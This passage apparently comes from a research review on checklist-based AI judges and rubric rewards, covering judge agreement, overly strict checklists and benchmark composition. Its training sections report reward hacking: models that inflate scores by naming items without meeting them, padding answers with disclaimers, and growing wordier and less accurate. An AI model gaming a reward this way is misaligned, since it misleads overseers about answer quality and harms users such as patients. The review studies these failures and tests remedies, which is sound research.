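| USR | +.027 (.007 to .047) | +.005 (−.011 to .023) |

Han and Kim measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha. Their measure of agreement with people varied by data set; for SummEval it was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. They had decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it reached .05 and its interval excluded zero. Only the gain on SummEval qualified. No change in agreement with people was statistically significant after correction for the nine planned comparisons. The edits to HealthBench affected only 15 per cent of the cases tested, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect there.

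The averages for SummEval show what each kind of edit did:

| Instructions | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .577 | .501 |
| Original, shown as a list | .556 | .480 |
| List with disputed clauses clarified | .646 | .494 |
| List with other clauses clarified | .572 | .516 |

Turning the instructions into a list slightly lowered agreement among the judges, so the list format alone does not explain why checklists raise agreement. Clarifying the disputed clauses produced the most agreement, but clarifying the other clauses brought the judges closest to the experts. The difference in closeness to the experts was at the edge of statistical significance, though it had the same direction in all three data sets.

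The editing model had evidence that judges read a clause in two ways, but none about which reading the human raters had used. Suppose some judges accept 5 milligrams as "a starting dose" and others do not. The editing model could resolve the disagreement by rewriting the clause to accept any stated dose or to require a safe one, but only the second would protect the patient. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

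Their result is weaker evidence of shared error than it may seem. They compared the experts with the average of all five judges, and averaging had already removed most of the random error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the rise in alpha from .577 to .646 increases the reliability of that average only from .87 to .90. If the clearer wording had only reduced random error, Spearman's attenuation formula would predict a rise in agreement with the experts from .501 to about .509. This figure is rough because the formula was not made for Kendall's tau, but the interval of −.037 to .021 easily includes a gain of .008. The experiment makes a large gain in accuracy unlikely, but it doesn't show whether alpha rose because the judges made less random error or because they made more shared error.

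Han and Kim did find one clear shared error while checking their judges beforehand. One HealthBench item is met only if an answer does not ask the user for more information. They tested the judges on this item with an answer that contained only questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, then marked the item as met. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without an explanation.

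### How extra items make a judge too strict

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding items to a checklist, using 160 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which AI models had to answer questions or summarise news using only a supplied text. Human annotators had found unsupported claims, or hallucinations, in half of the responses and judged the rest faithful to the text.

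Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ten general yes-or-no items and ranked them by importance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the responses without a checklist and with the top three, six or ten items. A response had to satisfy every item to pass.

| Checklist | Faithful responses passed | Hallucinated responses caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 items | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
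| 6 items | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 items | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two figures, so good and bad responses count equally:

no checklist: (80.6 + 88.1) / 2 = 84.4

ten items: (41.2 + 95.0) / 2 = 68.1

A ten-item checklist caught about 7 per cent more of the hallucinated responses but halved the share of faithful responses that passed. A three-item checklist did about as well as no checklist.

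Small errors compound when a response must satisfy every item. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5 per cent of good responses, and these mistakes are independent, only .95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of good responses pass. Someone checking the items one at a time would see little wrong.

Some of the RAGTruth items were much worse. One forbade conclusions that went beyond what the text directly supported, and more than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed it. For instance, one question was why Oracle had two chief executives. The supplied articles reported that its founder had stepped down and named two successors, and one response gave this as the reason. The annotators accepted it, but the judge failed it for drawing an unsupported conclusion.

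A longer checklist need not reject more correct work if its items cover only what the task requires. In another experiment, Asgari and colleagues had model judges grade reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud-computing accounts. With two, four and six items written by hand, one judge caught 52, 74 and 100 per cent of the flawed reports, and passed 96 per cent of the correct ones each time. With twelve items that Claude Opus had written for the same accounts, it passed only 4 per cent of the correct reports. Many of these reports failed because they lacked things that were not part of the task, such as advice on how to fix each weakness.

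The rule for combining items can matter as much as the items. When the judge read the ten RAGTruth items as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0 per cent of faithful responses. In the security experiment, a model-written list passed 5.6 per cent of correct reports when every item was required and 69.4 per cent when one failure was allowed. A weighted total is also more lenient than requiring every item, but a response with a fatal error can still score well.

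### How a test set can hide the loss

Developers often test judges on collections of answers in which they have planted errors. If most of the answers are flawed, ordinary accuracy mainly measures how many errors the judge catches, and wrongly rejected good answers hardly count. Applying the RAGTruth rates to test sets with different shares of flawed responses gives:

| Share of responses that are flawed | Accuracy without a checklist | Accuracy with ten items |
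|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.4% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 84.4% | 68.1% |
| 10% | 81.4% | 46.6% |

On the first test set, the ten-item list appears to be an improvement, and it would remain one on any set where more than about 85 per cent of the responses were flawed. Asgari and colleagues give a more extreme example from their security reports. One model-written checklist caught 98.6 per cent of flawed reports but passed only 5.6 per cent of correct ones. It would score 89 per cent on a set that was nine-tenths flawed and 52 per cent, about the same as guessing, on an evenly divided one.

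A strict judge can still be worth using when a missed error could kill someone. Suppose ten of a thousand medical answers are dangerous and the judge's error rates are the same as on RAGTruth. Without a checklist, the judge would catch about nine of the ten and also send 190 safe answers to a pharmacist. With three items, it would still catch about nine and send 220 safe answers. With ten items, it would catch nine or ten and send about 580. Going from three items to ten would therefore add about 360 false alarms to catch perhaps one more dangerous answer.

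### Examples, context and separate questions

Edited checklists can also bring model judges' scores closer to people's. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on school essays that people had already graded for qualities such as organisation and word choice. The edited checklist added context and three graded examples, and put each quality in a separate request.

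GPT-4o always agreed more with the human graders when it used the edited version than when it scored all the qualities at once with the original instructions. The gains in Kendall's tau ranged from .002 to .115, with the largest for word choice on one essay topic, where agreement rose from .439 to .554. Llama's results were mixed. For word choice on the same topic, its agreement was .547 with separate requests without the examples or extra context, but .507 with the full edited version.

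Huynh and colleagues also had the models judge how well AI answers followed instructions. Agreement between GPT-4o's overall scores and people's was .536. On yes-or-no items, agreement was .464 when GPT-4o answered each item separately and .167 when it answered them all together. When it answered them together, it leaned heavily towards "yes", which resembles the halo effect in human examiners.

These figures do not show that overall scores were more accurate, because Huynh and colleagues compared each format with human ratings in that format. They also used the human graders' opinions as their only standard, and both models are now old. Still, the experiment suggests that asking a model judge about one item at a time is an easy precaution.

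### What separates helpful from harmful checklists

A helpful checklist covers everything the task needs and nothing else. Models often fail at this when they write their own lists. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two small models choose the better of two answers. In each pair, the worse answer was better presented. The models also wrote checklists for the task, and GPT-5 rated the quality of each. The table shows how often the models chose correctly on 300 pairs that had at least one good and one poor list.

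| Checklist | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The comparison is partly circular because GPT-5 saw both answers when it rated a list and was instructed to give a low rating to lists that would lead to the wrong choice. The experiment shows how strongly a list can influence a judge, but not that anyone could have identified the good lists before seeing the answers. Its result fits the *RubricBench* experiment, where people also chose far better with some lists than with others.

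One task in the *C2* experiment was to write a program that finds the elements common to two arrays without using any extra data structures. A good checklist included a check that the program kept to that limit, while a poor one required the program both to store its results in a list and to avoid doing so. Kawabata and Sugawara examined 80 of Qwen's checklists without knowing which version of the model had written them, and found no fault in 35 per cent. About a third were vague, a quarter contained irrelevant items, a fifth left out something important and an eighth demanded too much.

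They then trained the model to write lists that led a judge to the right choice. The share of lists without faults rose to 53 per cent and vague lists almost disappeared, but the number with excessive requirements rose from 10 to 15. That increase could be due to chance, or it could be a side effect of writing items that separate two answers sharply, since adding a requirement is an easy way to do so.

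Kawabata and Sugawara also trained the judge to reject misleading checklists and decide without them. When nine in ten checklists were poor, the trained judge chose correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for an ordinary Qwen judge. When nine in ten were good, the trained judge scored 76 per cent and the ordinary one 73 per cent.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested a simpler way to decide when to use a checklist. They had each AI judge evaluate the same item ten times and used a checklist only if its verdicts varied. This helped significantly in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist-writing method when the judge compared two answers, but in none of the 48 when it graded a single answer. No checklist-writing method worked best in all cases.

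Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist items one at a time to find out which ones help. Among items that brought a small AI judge's scores closer to people's, about 60 per cent restated a key part of the request, and about 30 per cent covered something important that the request had left unsaid. In checklists that moved the scores further from people's, about 40 per cent of the items made agreement worse, usually only slightly.

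Many of the harmful items looked sensible. The researchers considered more than 85 per cent of those they examined usable, and 77 per cent of the usable ones matched items that people had written. The problem may have been the human scores. On the answers that judges graded one at a time, human raters' scores correlated only .35 with one another for easy requests and .52 for hard ones. An item that catches a real error the raters missed will look harmful when it is measured against their scores.

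Whether a list helps also depends on the kind of error. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave model judges questions with several correct answers and a complete reference answer. Half of the answers to be judged left out half of the reference. When GPT-4.1 listed the claims in an answer and checked each one, it identified only 16 per cent of the incomplete answers, because every claim they made was true. When it listed the claims in the reference and looked for them in the answer, it identified 87 per cent. For answers that repeated common misconceptions, checking the answer's own claims worked at least as well as an overall verdict.

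If most severe errors in medical advice are omissions, as in *First, do NOHARM*, checklist items should come from what a complete answer must contain. But that depends on how complete an answer has to be. One author labelled 60 of the cases by a looser standard, and under those labels, checking the answer's own claims did slightly better than giving an overall verdict.

Asgari and colleagues wrote the six-item lists for their security experiment knowing which errors they had planted, which helps to explain why the lists caught every one. They later added twelve reports that each omitted a weakness the lists did not cover, and all twelve passed the lists' checks. An open item, asking whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, caught all twelve. It worked because the judge could compare each report with a full inventory of the account.

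Asking a model to improve the checklists made them worse. Claude Opus reviewed the handwritten lists four times for gaps and ambiguity, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97 to 6 per cent, mostly because it added requirements that reports give advice on fixing the weaknesses. In a second attempt, the share fell to 11 per cent. When Claude Opus reviewed lists that contained the open item, it usually deleted the item as too vague. Three Claude models judged reports using one set of revised lists, and each passed the same 6 per cent of correct reports. Across this and five other versions of the lists, their verdicts matched on about 99 per cent of reports.

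Examples with known answers helped more. Claude Opus's original checklists had passed 6 per cent of correct reports. After the model saw 36 reports labelled pass or fail, they passed more than 80 per cent and still caught as many flawed ones. On RAGTruth, 48 labelled responses raised the share of faithful responses passed from 43 to 71 per cent, while the share of hallucinated ones caught fell only slightly, from 91 to 89 per cent. That gives a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent on the 112 responses kept for testing, compared with the 84 per cent the judge had reached without any checklist on the full set of 160.

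## Training AI models on checklist scores

A gap in a checklist does limited harm when a judge uses the list to test a finished model. It can do more harm in training, which reinforces any habit that raises the score, including those that exploit the gap. A model can write hundreds of thousands of answers during training, so some are likely to exploit it. Models trained on checklist scores have improved on most tests, but in several experiments they also became wordier and less accurate in ways their checklists barely measured.

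### How the checklist reward works

The usual formula for the checklist reward is:

reward = total weight of satisfied items / total weight of all items

If an item describes a fault, an answer earns its weight by avoiding the fault.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard calculation gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The table shows how two invented answers score under the weights used in the paper's experiments. The long answer explains everything well but recommends 500 mEq. The short one recommends about 150 mEq and adds only that doctors correct part of the deficit first because rapid correction is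 dangerous.

| Item | Weight | Long answer, wrong dose | Short answer, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard calculation | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows each step of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | yes | no |
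| Explains what the blood result means | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Mentions the risk of rapid correction | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | 5.3 | 4.3 / 5.3 = .81 | 2.6 / 5.3 = .49 |

The dose has the joint highest weight, but the easier items more than make up for it.

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so if all 16 answers get the dose wrong, the checklist item about the dose has no effect and the model learns from the easier items.

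*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how edits to a model's answers changed a checklist-based reward, before the model was trained on it. The experiment used answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points.

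### Evidence that checklist rewards help

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. Larger models wrote a checklist for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers during training. In one version, a formula added up the scores for the separate items. In another, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

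Training on a single score guided by a checklist worked best. Compared with training on a plain 1-to-10 score, it improved results in relative terms by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. This differs from the hiring studies, where formulas usually combined information better than people did. One possible reason is that the formula's weights here were guesses, while a judge giving a single score can still consider something the checklist leaves out.

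A smaller experiment separated the effect of the checklist from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. The table shows the models' HealthBench scores.

| Judge's score during training | No reference answer | Reference answer used |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall score guided by a checklist | 32.0% | 35.9% |

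In the top row, the judge saw the reference answer directly, whereas in the bottom row a model used it to help write the checklist. A checklist alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and using both helped most. The advantage of a checklist also depended on the judge, ranging across four judges from 0.1 points with a mid-sized Qwen model to 4.7 with the smallest.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested checklists on 130,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots. For each request, a large Qwen model read several answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail, with a weight for each. The same model then scored pairs of answers from 0 to 100 on every item, averaging 25 attempts to reduce random error. Small programs helped check items such as whether a word appeared.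 The researchers then trained a smaller Qwen model to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average.

The researchers also trained models on scores the same judge gave without a checklist, and on scores from Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences between whole answers.

| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
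| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

InFoBench and FollowBench divide each request into requirements and check whether an answer meets them. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a model judge compares whole answers with another model's. The checklist beat the same judge without one on all four tests, which is good evidence that the list itself helped. But the reward model did better on both tests of whole answers, so the paper's title is too general.

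The checklist scores were also a poor measure of safety. In a set of answer pairs with known preferences, they were higher for the preferred answer in 71.4 per cent of the safety cases, compared with 93.0 per cent for Skywork's scores. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method is not a substitute for safety training.

### Criterion contamination in AI tests

HealthBench, InFoBench, FollowBench and IFEval score answers with checklists, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use overall preferences, and GPQA-Diamond uses an answer key. Checklist training raised the average IFEval score from 77.3 to 78.6. Gunjal and colleagues did not test their trained models on overall preferences, so their largest gains were all on a checklist test.

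Such gains may reflect criterion contamination. A model trained on checklists may learn to mention as many relevant topics as possible, state the obvious and add standard warnings. Another checklist will probably reward the same habits, whether or not they improve the answer. The training and test scores then both partly measure something other than answer quality, as when an interviewer and a supervisor both reward charm. Testing the model on different questions does not remove this problem.

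Some of Gunjal and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They had six models write checklists without reference answers. Training on these lists gave HealthBench scores between 31.1 and 34.2 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for training on a plain overall score. Even lists by a 7-billion-parameter model gave 31.9 per cent, and a model that small probably added little medical knowledge. Its lists may have helped the judge assess answers more carefully, or training on them may have produced habits that score well on any checklist test.

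Another result suggests that the effect of contamination is limited. Training on HealthBench's own physician-written checklists gave a score of 34.8 per cent, slightly below the 35.9 per cent from checklists that a model wrote using reference answers. Using checklists written by the same people as the test therefore gave no visible advantage, though all the checklists may still have rewarded similar habits.

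A gain on an overall-preference test is harder to explain this way, because the judge can penalise padding or errors that no checklist item covers. The checklist-trained model's 3.3-point gain on Arena-Hard is therefore better evidence of improvement than its larger gain on InFoBench. Correcting for style raised the Arena-Hard gain to 5.6 points, so longer or more heavily formatted answers do not seem to explain it. On AlpacaEval, however, correcting for length reduced the gain from 2.7 points to 0.9.

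Overall-preference tests can be contaminated too. A reward model trained on overall preferences may favour long answers, as the test judge does. Skywork's lead over the checklist on AlpacaEval fell from 8.6 points to 4.4 after correction for length. Scoring against an answer key avoids both kinds of contamination, but it works only for questions with a single correct answer.

### Items that the judge misapplies

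*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can raise its score without improving. The judge may credit an item that the answer does not satisfy, or the checklist may omit something important even though the judge applies every item correctly.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then marked the answers with the same checklists. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of items and the stronger judge on 92.1 per cent.

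Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Medical: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

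With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Random mistakes alone would not explain that rise, although they would increase the share of wrong credits if the model stopped improving, because they would then make up more of the new credits. The same pattern appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

On a separate set of answers, the stronger training judge matched medical experts' marks about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been right.

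The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, an item had several parts and the judge gave credit for only some of them. In the second, the judge credited a point that the answer only implied. In the third, it accepted a related statement in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

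*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges credit a checklist item only when the answer contains the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for an item, deleting everything that satisfied it and leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited the item in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. These figures may be somewhat too high if GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content. In a separate case, an item required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gave it credit.

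Fan and Yoon reduced such mistakes by having the judge also score whether the required content was present and whether evidence supported it, then giving each item the lowest of its scores. Their full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test with an answer key, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary checklist training, depending on the model. The method also changed the weights, clarified the items and rewarded answers from which another model could recover specific facts, so the stricter judging may not account for the whole gain.

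### Qualities that the checklist omits

Training with a stronger judge did not stop the panel's preference from depending on the checklists. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the one trained with the stronger judge. The three panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when they used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not. When judging without checklists, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

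| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, by 1.07 points. Correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

A likely explanation is the content of the checklists. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of writing, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Only 8.6 per cent went to items that require the absence of something, such as false statements or invented rules. By this classification, all ten items on the thyroid checklist reward presence. Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead a patient.

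During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6 per cent of presence items to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence items they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. But the panel's safety rating did not rise, which suggests that the added disclaimers did little to make the advice safer.

The fall in correctness could reflect longer answers rather than a larger share of false statements, because the judges were instructed to rate correctness by the number of errors. An answer with no detectable errors earned a 7, and one with five or more earned a 1. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers that satisfied more items contained more false statements, but that the proportion of false statements was almost unrelated to the number of items satisfied. A patient may still be worse off with more false statements,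 because a single one about a dose can do harm even if the rest of the answer is true.

All these judges were AI models. The instructions for judges without a checklist named five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and directed them to mark down long lists that contained several errors. With different instructions, they might have penalised length less. The result was also weaker on HealthBench, whose checklists give 22.5 per cent of their weight to absence items. The overall rating there fell by only 0.24 points. On questions where both kinds of judging produced a clear winner, judges without a checklist preferred the original model 57 per cent of the time. Each setting had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could also have affected the results.

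*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Two model judges compared trained and untrained models without seeing a checklist. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

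The two judges agreed that checklist training made medical answers worse and writing better. In science, however, they reached almost opposite conclusions about the same models, so at least one was badly wrong or valued something quite different. A difference between verdicts with and without a checklist is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which verdict is right.

Human experts would provide a more independent check. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare an AI model's work with an expert's on the same task and give an overall verdict. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses real freelance projects and counts how often people find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best result was 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so recent progress is not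 just an artefact of checklist tests. But developers change many things between models, so the rise does not show whether checklist rewards contributed. To find out, people would have to judge the work of two models that differed only in their training reward.

### Stopping early and dropping items

Viswanathan and colleagues found that in early runs their model sometimes described the answer it would give without giving it. They fixed this by adding a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring a direct response without irrelevant material. This kind of fix works only for faults that developers have already noticed.

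*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made it harder for a model to rely on any particular item by removing a random selection of items from each checklist at every training step. All the answers in a group were still scored on the same items, so their rewards remained comparable. A model stronger than the training judge scored the answers with the full checklists of HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a science test. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's best score during training and its average score late in training.

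| Items removed | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing checklist items barely changed the best scores, but it raised scores late in training by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Ordinary training stopped at its best point would have beaten the late results of every version in the table, so removing items is most useful when nobody knows when to stop training. Both tests also use checklists, and if they share the training checklists' tendency to reward answers for including something, that could have hidden other losses.

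Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel of stronger judges. They show the model the checklist, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. This likelihood rises as the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the checklist. In their four main runs, the likelihood correlated .91 to .97 with the panel's scores, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The method can show when a model stops getting better at satisfying the checklist, but not when satisfying the checklist makes its answers worse.

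### Grouping items that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to adding up item scores. If an answer earns credit for a group of items only when it satisfies all of them, easy items in the group can no longer make up for a missing critical one. In the bicarbonate example, one group might contain the calculation, the dose and the reason for partial correction. The long answer would earn nothing for that group because its dose is wrong.

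The experiment trained models with 4 billion parameters and scored them on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness came from separate items that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
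| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Items added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Items added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score guided by the checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training a model on the sum of checklist items raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' items for the case. Making answers 42 per cent shorter hardly helped, so length alone was not the cause. Grouping the same items recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Rewriting the groups worked slightly better, partly because each rewritten group gave no credit to an answer with a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care.

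One overall score guided by the checklist did just as well without any grouping, in line with Gunjal and colleagues' results. Strict grouping may therefore be unnecessary as long as the reward does not give separate credit for each item. Too much grouping can also cause problems. When the researchers put all the items in one group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of answers, so the model could learn nothing from those sets. Similarly, the judges that Asgari and colleagues tested rejected most good answers when an answer had to satisfy every item.

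Appropriateness stayed below the untrained model's 54.1 with all of these rewards. Training the model to imitate a collection of example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3 and also improved coverage, but it lowered scores on both a medical examination and GPQA-Diamond by more than 5 points.

The decline in quality may come partly from missing checklist items, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue, and partly from the way rewards combine the items, as this experiment suggests. Grouping changed only how the items were combined and recovered a third of the loss, so what the items omit could still have a large effect.

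### Using overall preferences to fill the gaps

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorted checklist items for chat answers into five broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style. During ordinary checklist training, the total score rose while scores on items about conciseness steadily fell. The model lost points on conciseness, which had little weight in the total, in exchange for gains on qualities with more weight.

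The first remedy was to compare answers within each group separately on every quality, then weight the qualities equally. This raised the average late in training from 67.4 to 72.5 on Arena-Hard and from 40.7 to 49.7 on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond gain is especially useful evidence because answers on that test are scored against an answer key. Dropping half the items at random gave 69.5 on Arena-Hard and 45.0 on GPQA-Diamond.

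Equal weights cannot help with a quality that no item covers. For these, Xia and colleagues turned to a reward model trained on overall preferences. They used a regression to predict its scores from the checklist qualities and kept only the part that the checklist could not explain:

extra signal = overall preference score − score predicted from the checklist

They then added this remainder to the reward as another quality. If the preference score and the checklist both reward clarity, the model does not get credit for it twice.

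| Training reward | Arena-Hard, late in training |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 |
| Checklist only | 67.4 |
| Overall preference only | 77.1 |
| Checklist and preference added together | 78.1 |
| Checklist plus the unexplained part of the preference | 79.6 |

On Arena-Hard, the preference score alone beat the checklist by nearly 10 points. Arena-Hard also uses overall preferences, so it may favour the same kinds of answer as the preference score. Adding the checklist to the preference score still raised the result by 2.5 points. Kahneman found something similar in the Israeli army, where separate trait scores and an interviewer's overall impression each contained information that the other lacked.

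Xia and colleagues tested this combination only on chat, because they had no ready-made preference model for medicine or science. In medicine, the remainder would help with a wrong dose only if the people or models that gave the preferences had noticed such errors.

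## Tests that separate better judgement from mere agreement

Suppose a team collects nurses' feedback on medical answers and is thinking of replacing its overall rating with a ten-item checklist. In a small trial, nurses agreed with each other far more when they used the checklist. Before switching, the team runs a study to find out whether the checklist also makes the nurses' judgements more accurate. The study's figures are invented.

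The team takes 200 AI answers to questions about starting a new medicine. For each answer, three nurses give only an overall rating, two complete the checklist, and another two complete a control list of irrelevant items. Nurses who complete either list then give an overall rating. No nurse rates the same answer twice.

### Choosing the criterion

The standard for accuracy has to be independent of the checklist. A doctor who has not seen the list plants one error in each of 100 answers chosen at random from 200, basing the errors on reports of real mistakes. The doctor also makes a harmless edit to each of the other 100, so that nurses can't recognise the answers with errors by their style.

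Errors are easy to plant badly. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes putting 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first attempt failed, and good errors turned out to require deleting text as well as inserting it. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Deletions matter even more in medical advice, where most severe errors are omissions. Someone should also check that each planted error is a real one. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw the original and altered versions of an experiment side by side and chose the sounder one. They learned what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judged whether it was fair and consequential.

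The size of the planted errors also affects the result. *EduPanel* discarded 8 of its 34 planted scores after screening, and experts caught the remaining false scores 44 per cent of the time. Detection rose from 29 per cent when the score was two points off to 55 per cent when it was four points off. A team that plants only glaring errors, or only subtle ones, will learn little about how often experts catch the other kind.

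Planted errors also cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. The team therefore asks two pharmacists to check every answer against reference works, spending half an hour on each, and to score it from 0 to 10. They see neither the checklist nor the nurses' marks. The average of their two scores has a reliability of .90. The planted errors serve as a check on the pharmacists, who find 96 of the 100.

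Extra time matters because experts can share a mistake. In *EduPanel*, all 12 experts accepted a biology video that put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, and one admitted not knowing enough to judge. The AI judge caught the error. But AI comments were also used to set the correct scores, so those scores were not independent of the AI. Measured against them, seeing the AI's ratings reduced the experts' average error by .14 points on a five-point scale. Measured against standards based only on the experts' unaided ratings, the reduction was .05 to .10 points.

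Faults later revealed by complaints or incident reports can also be used to test whether judgements are accurate, provided nobody used checklist scores to decide which answers to investigate. These sources will over-represent faults that are easy to notice. Some later outcomes also depend on more than the quality of the work. Yang and colleagues decided against using court results to judge legal writing because a strong brief can lose when the facts of the case are unfavourable.

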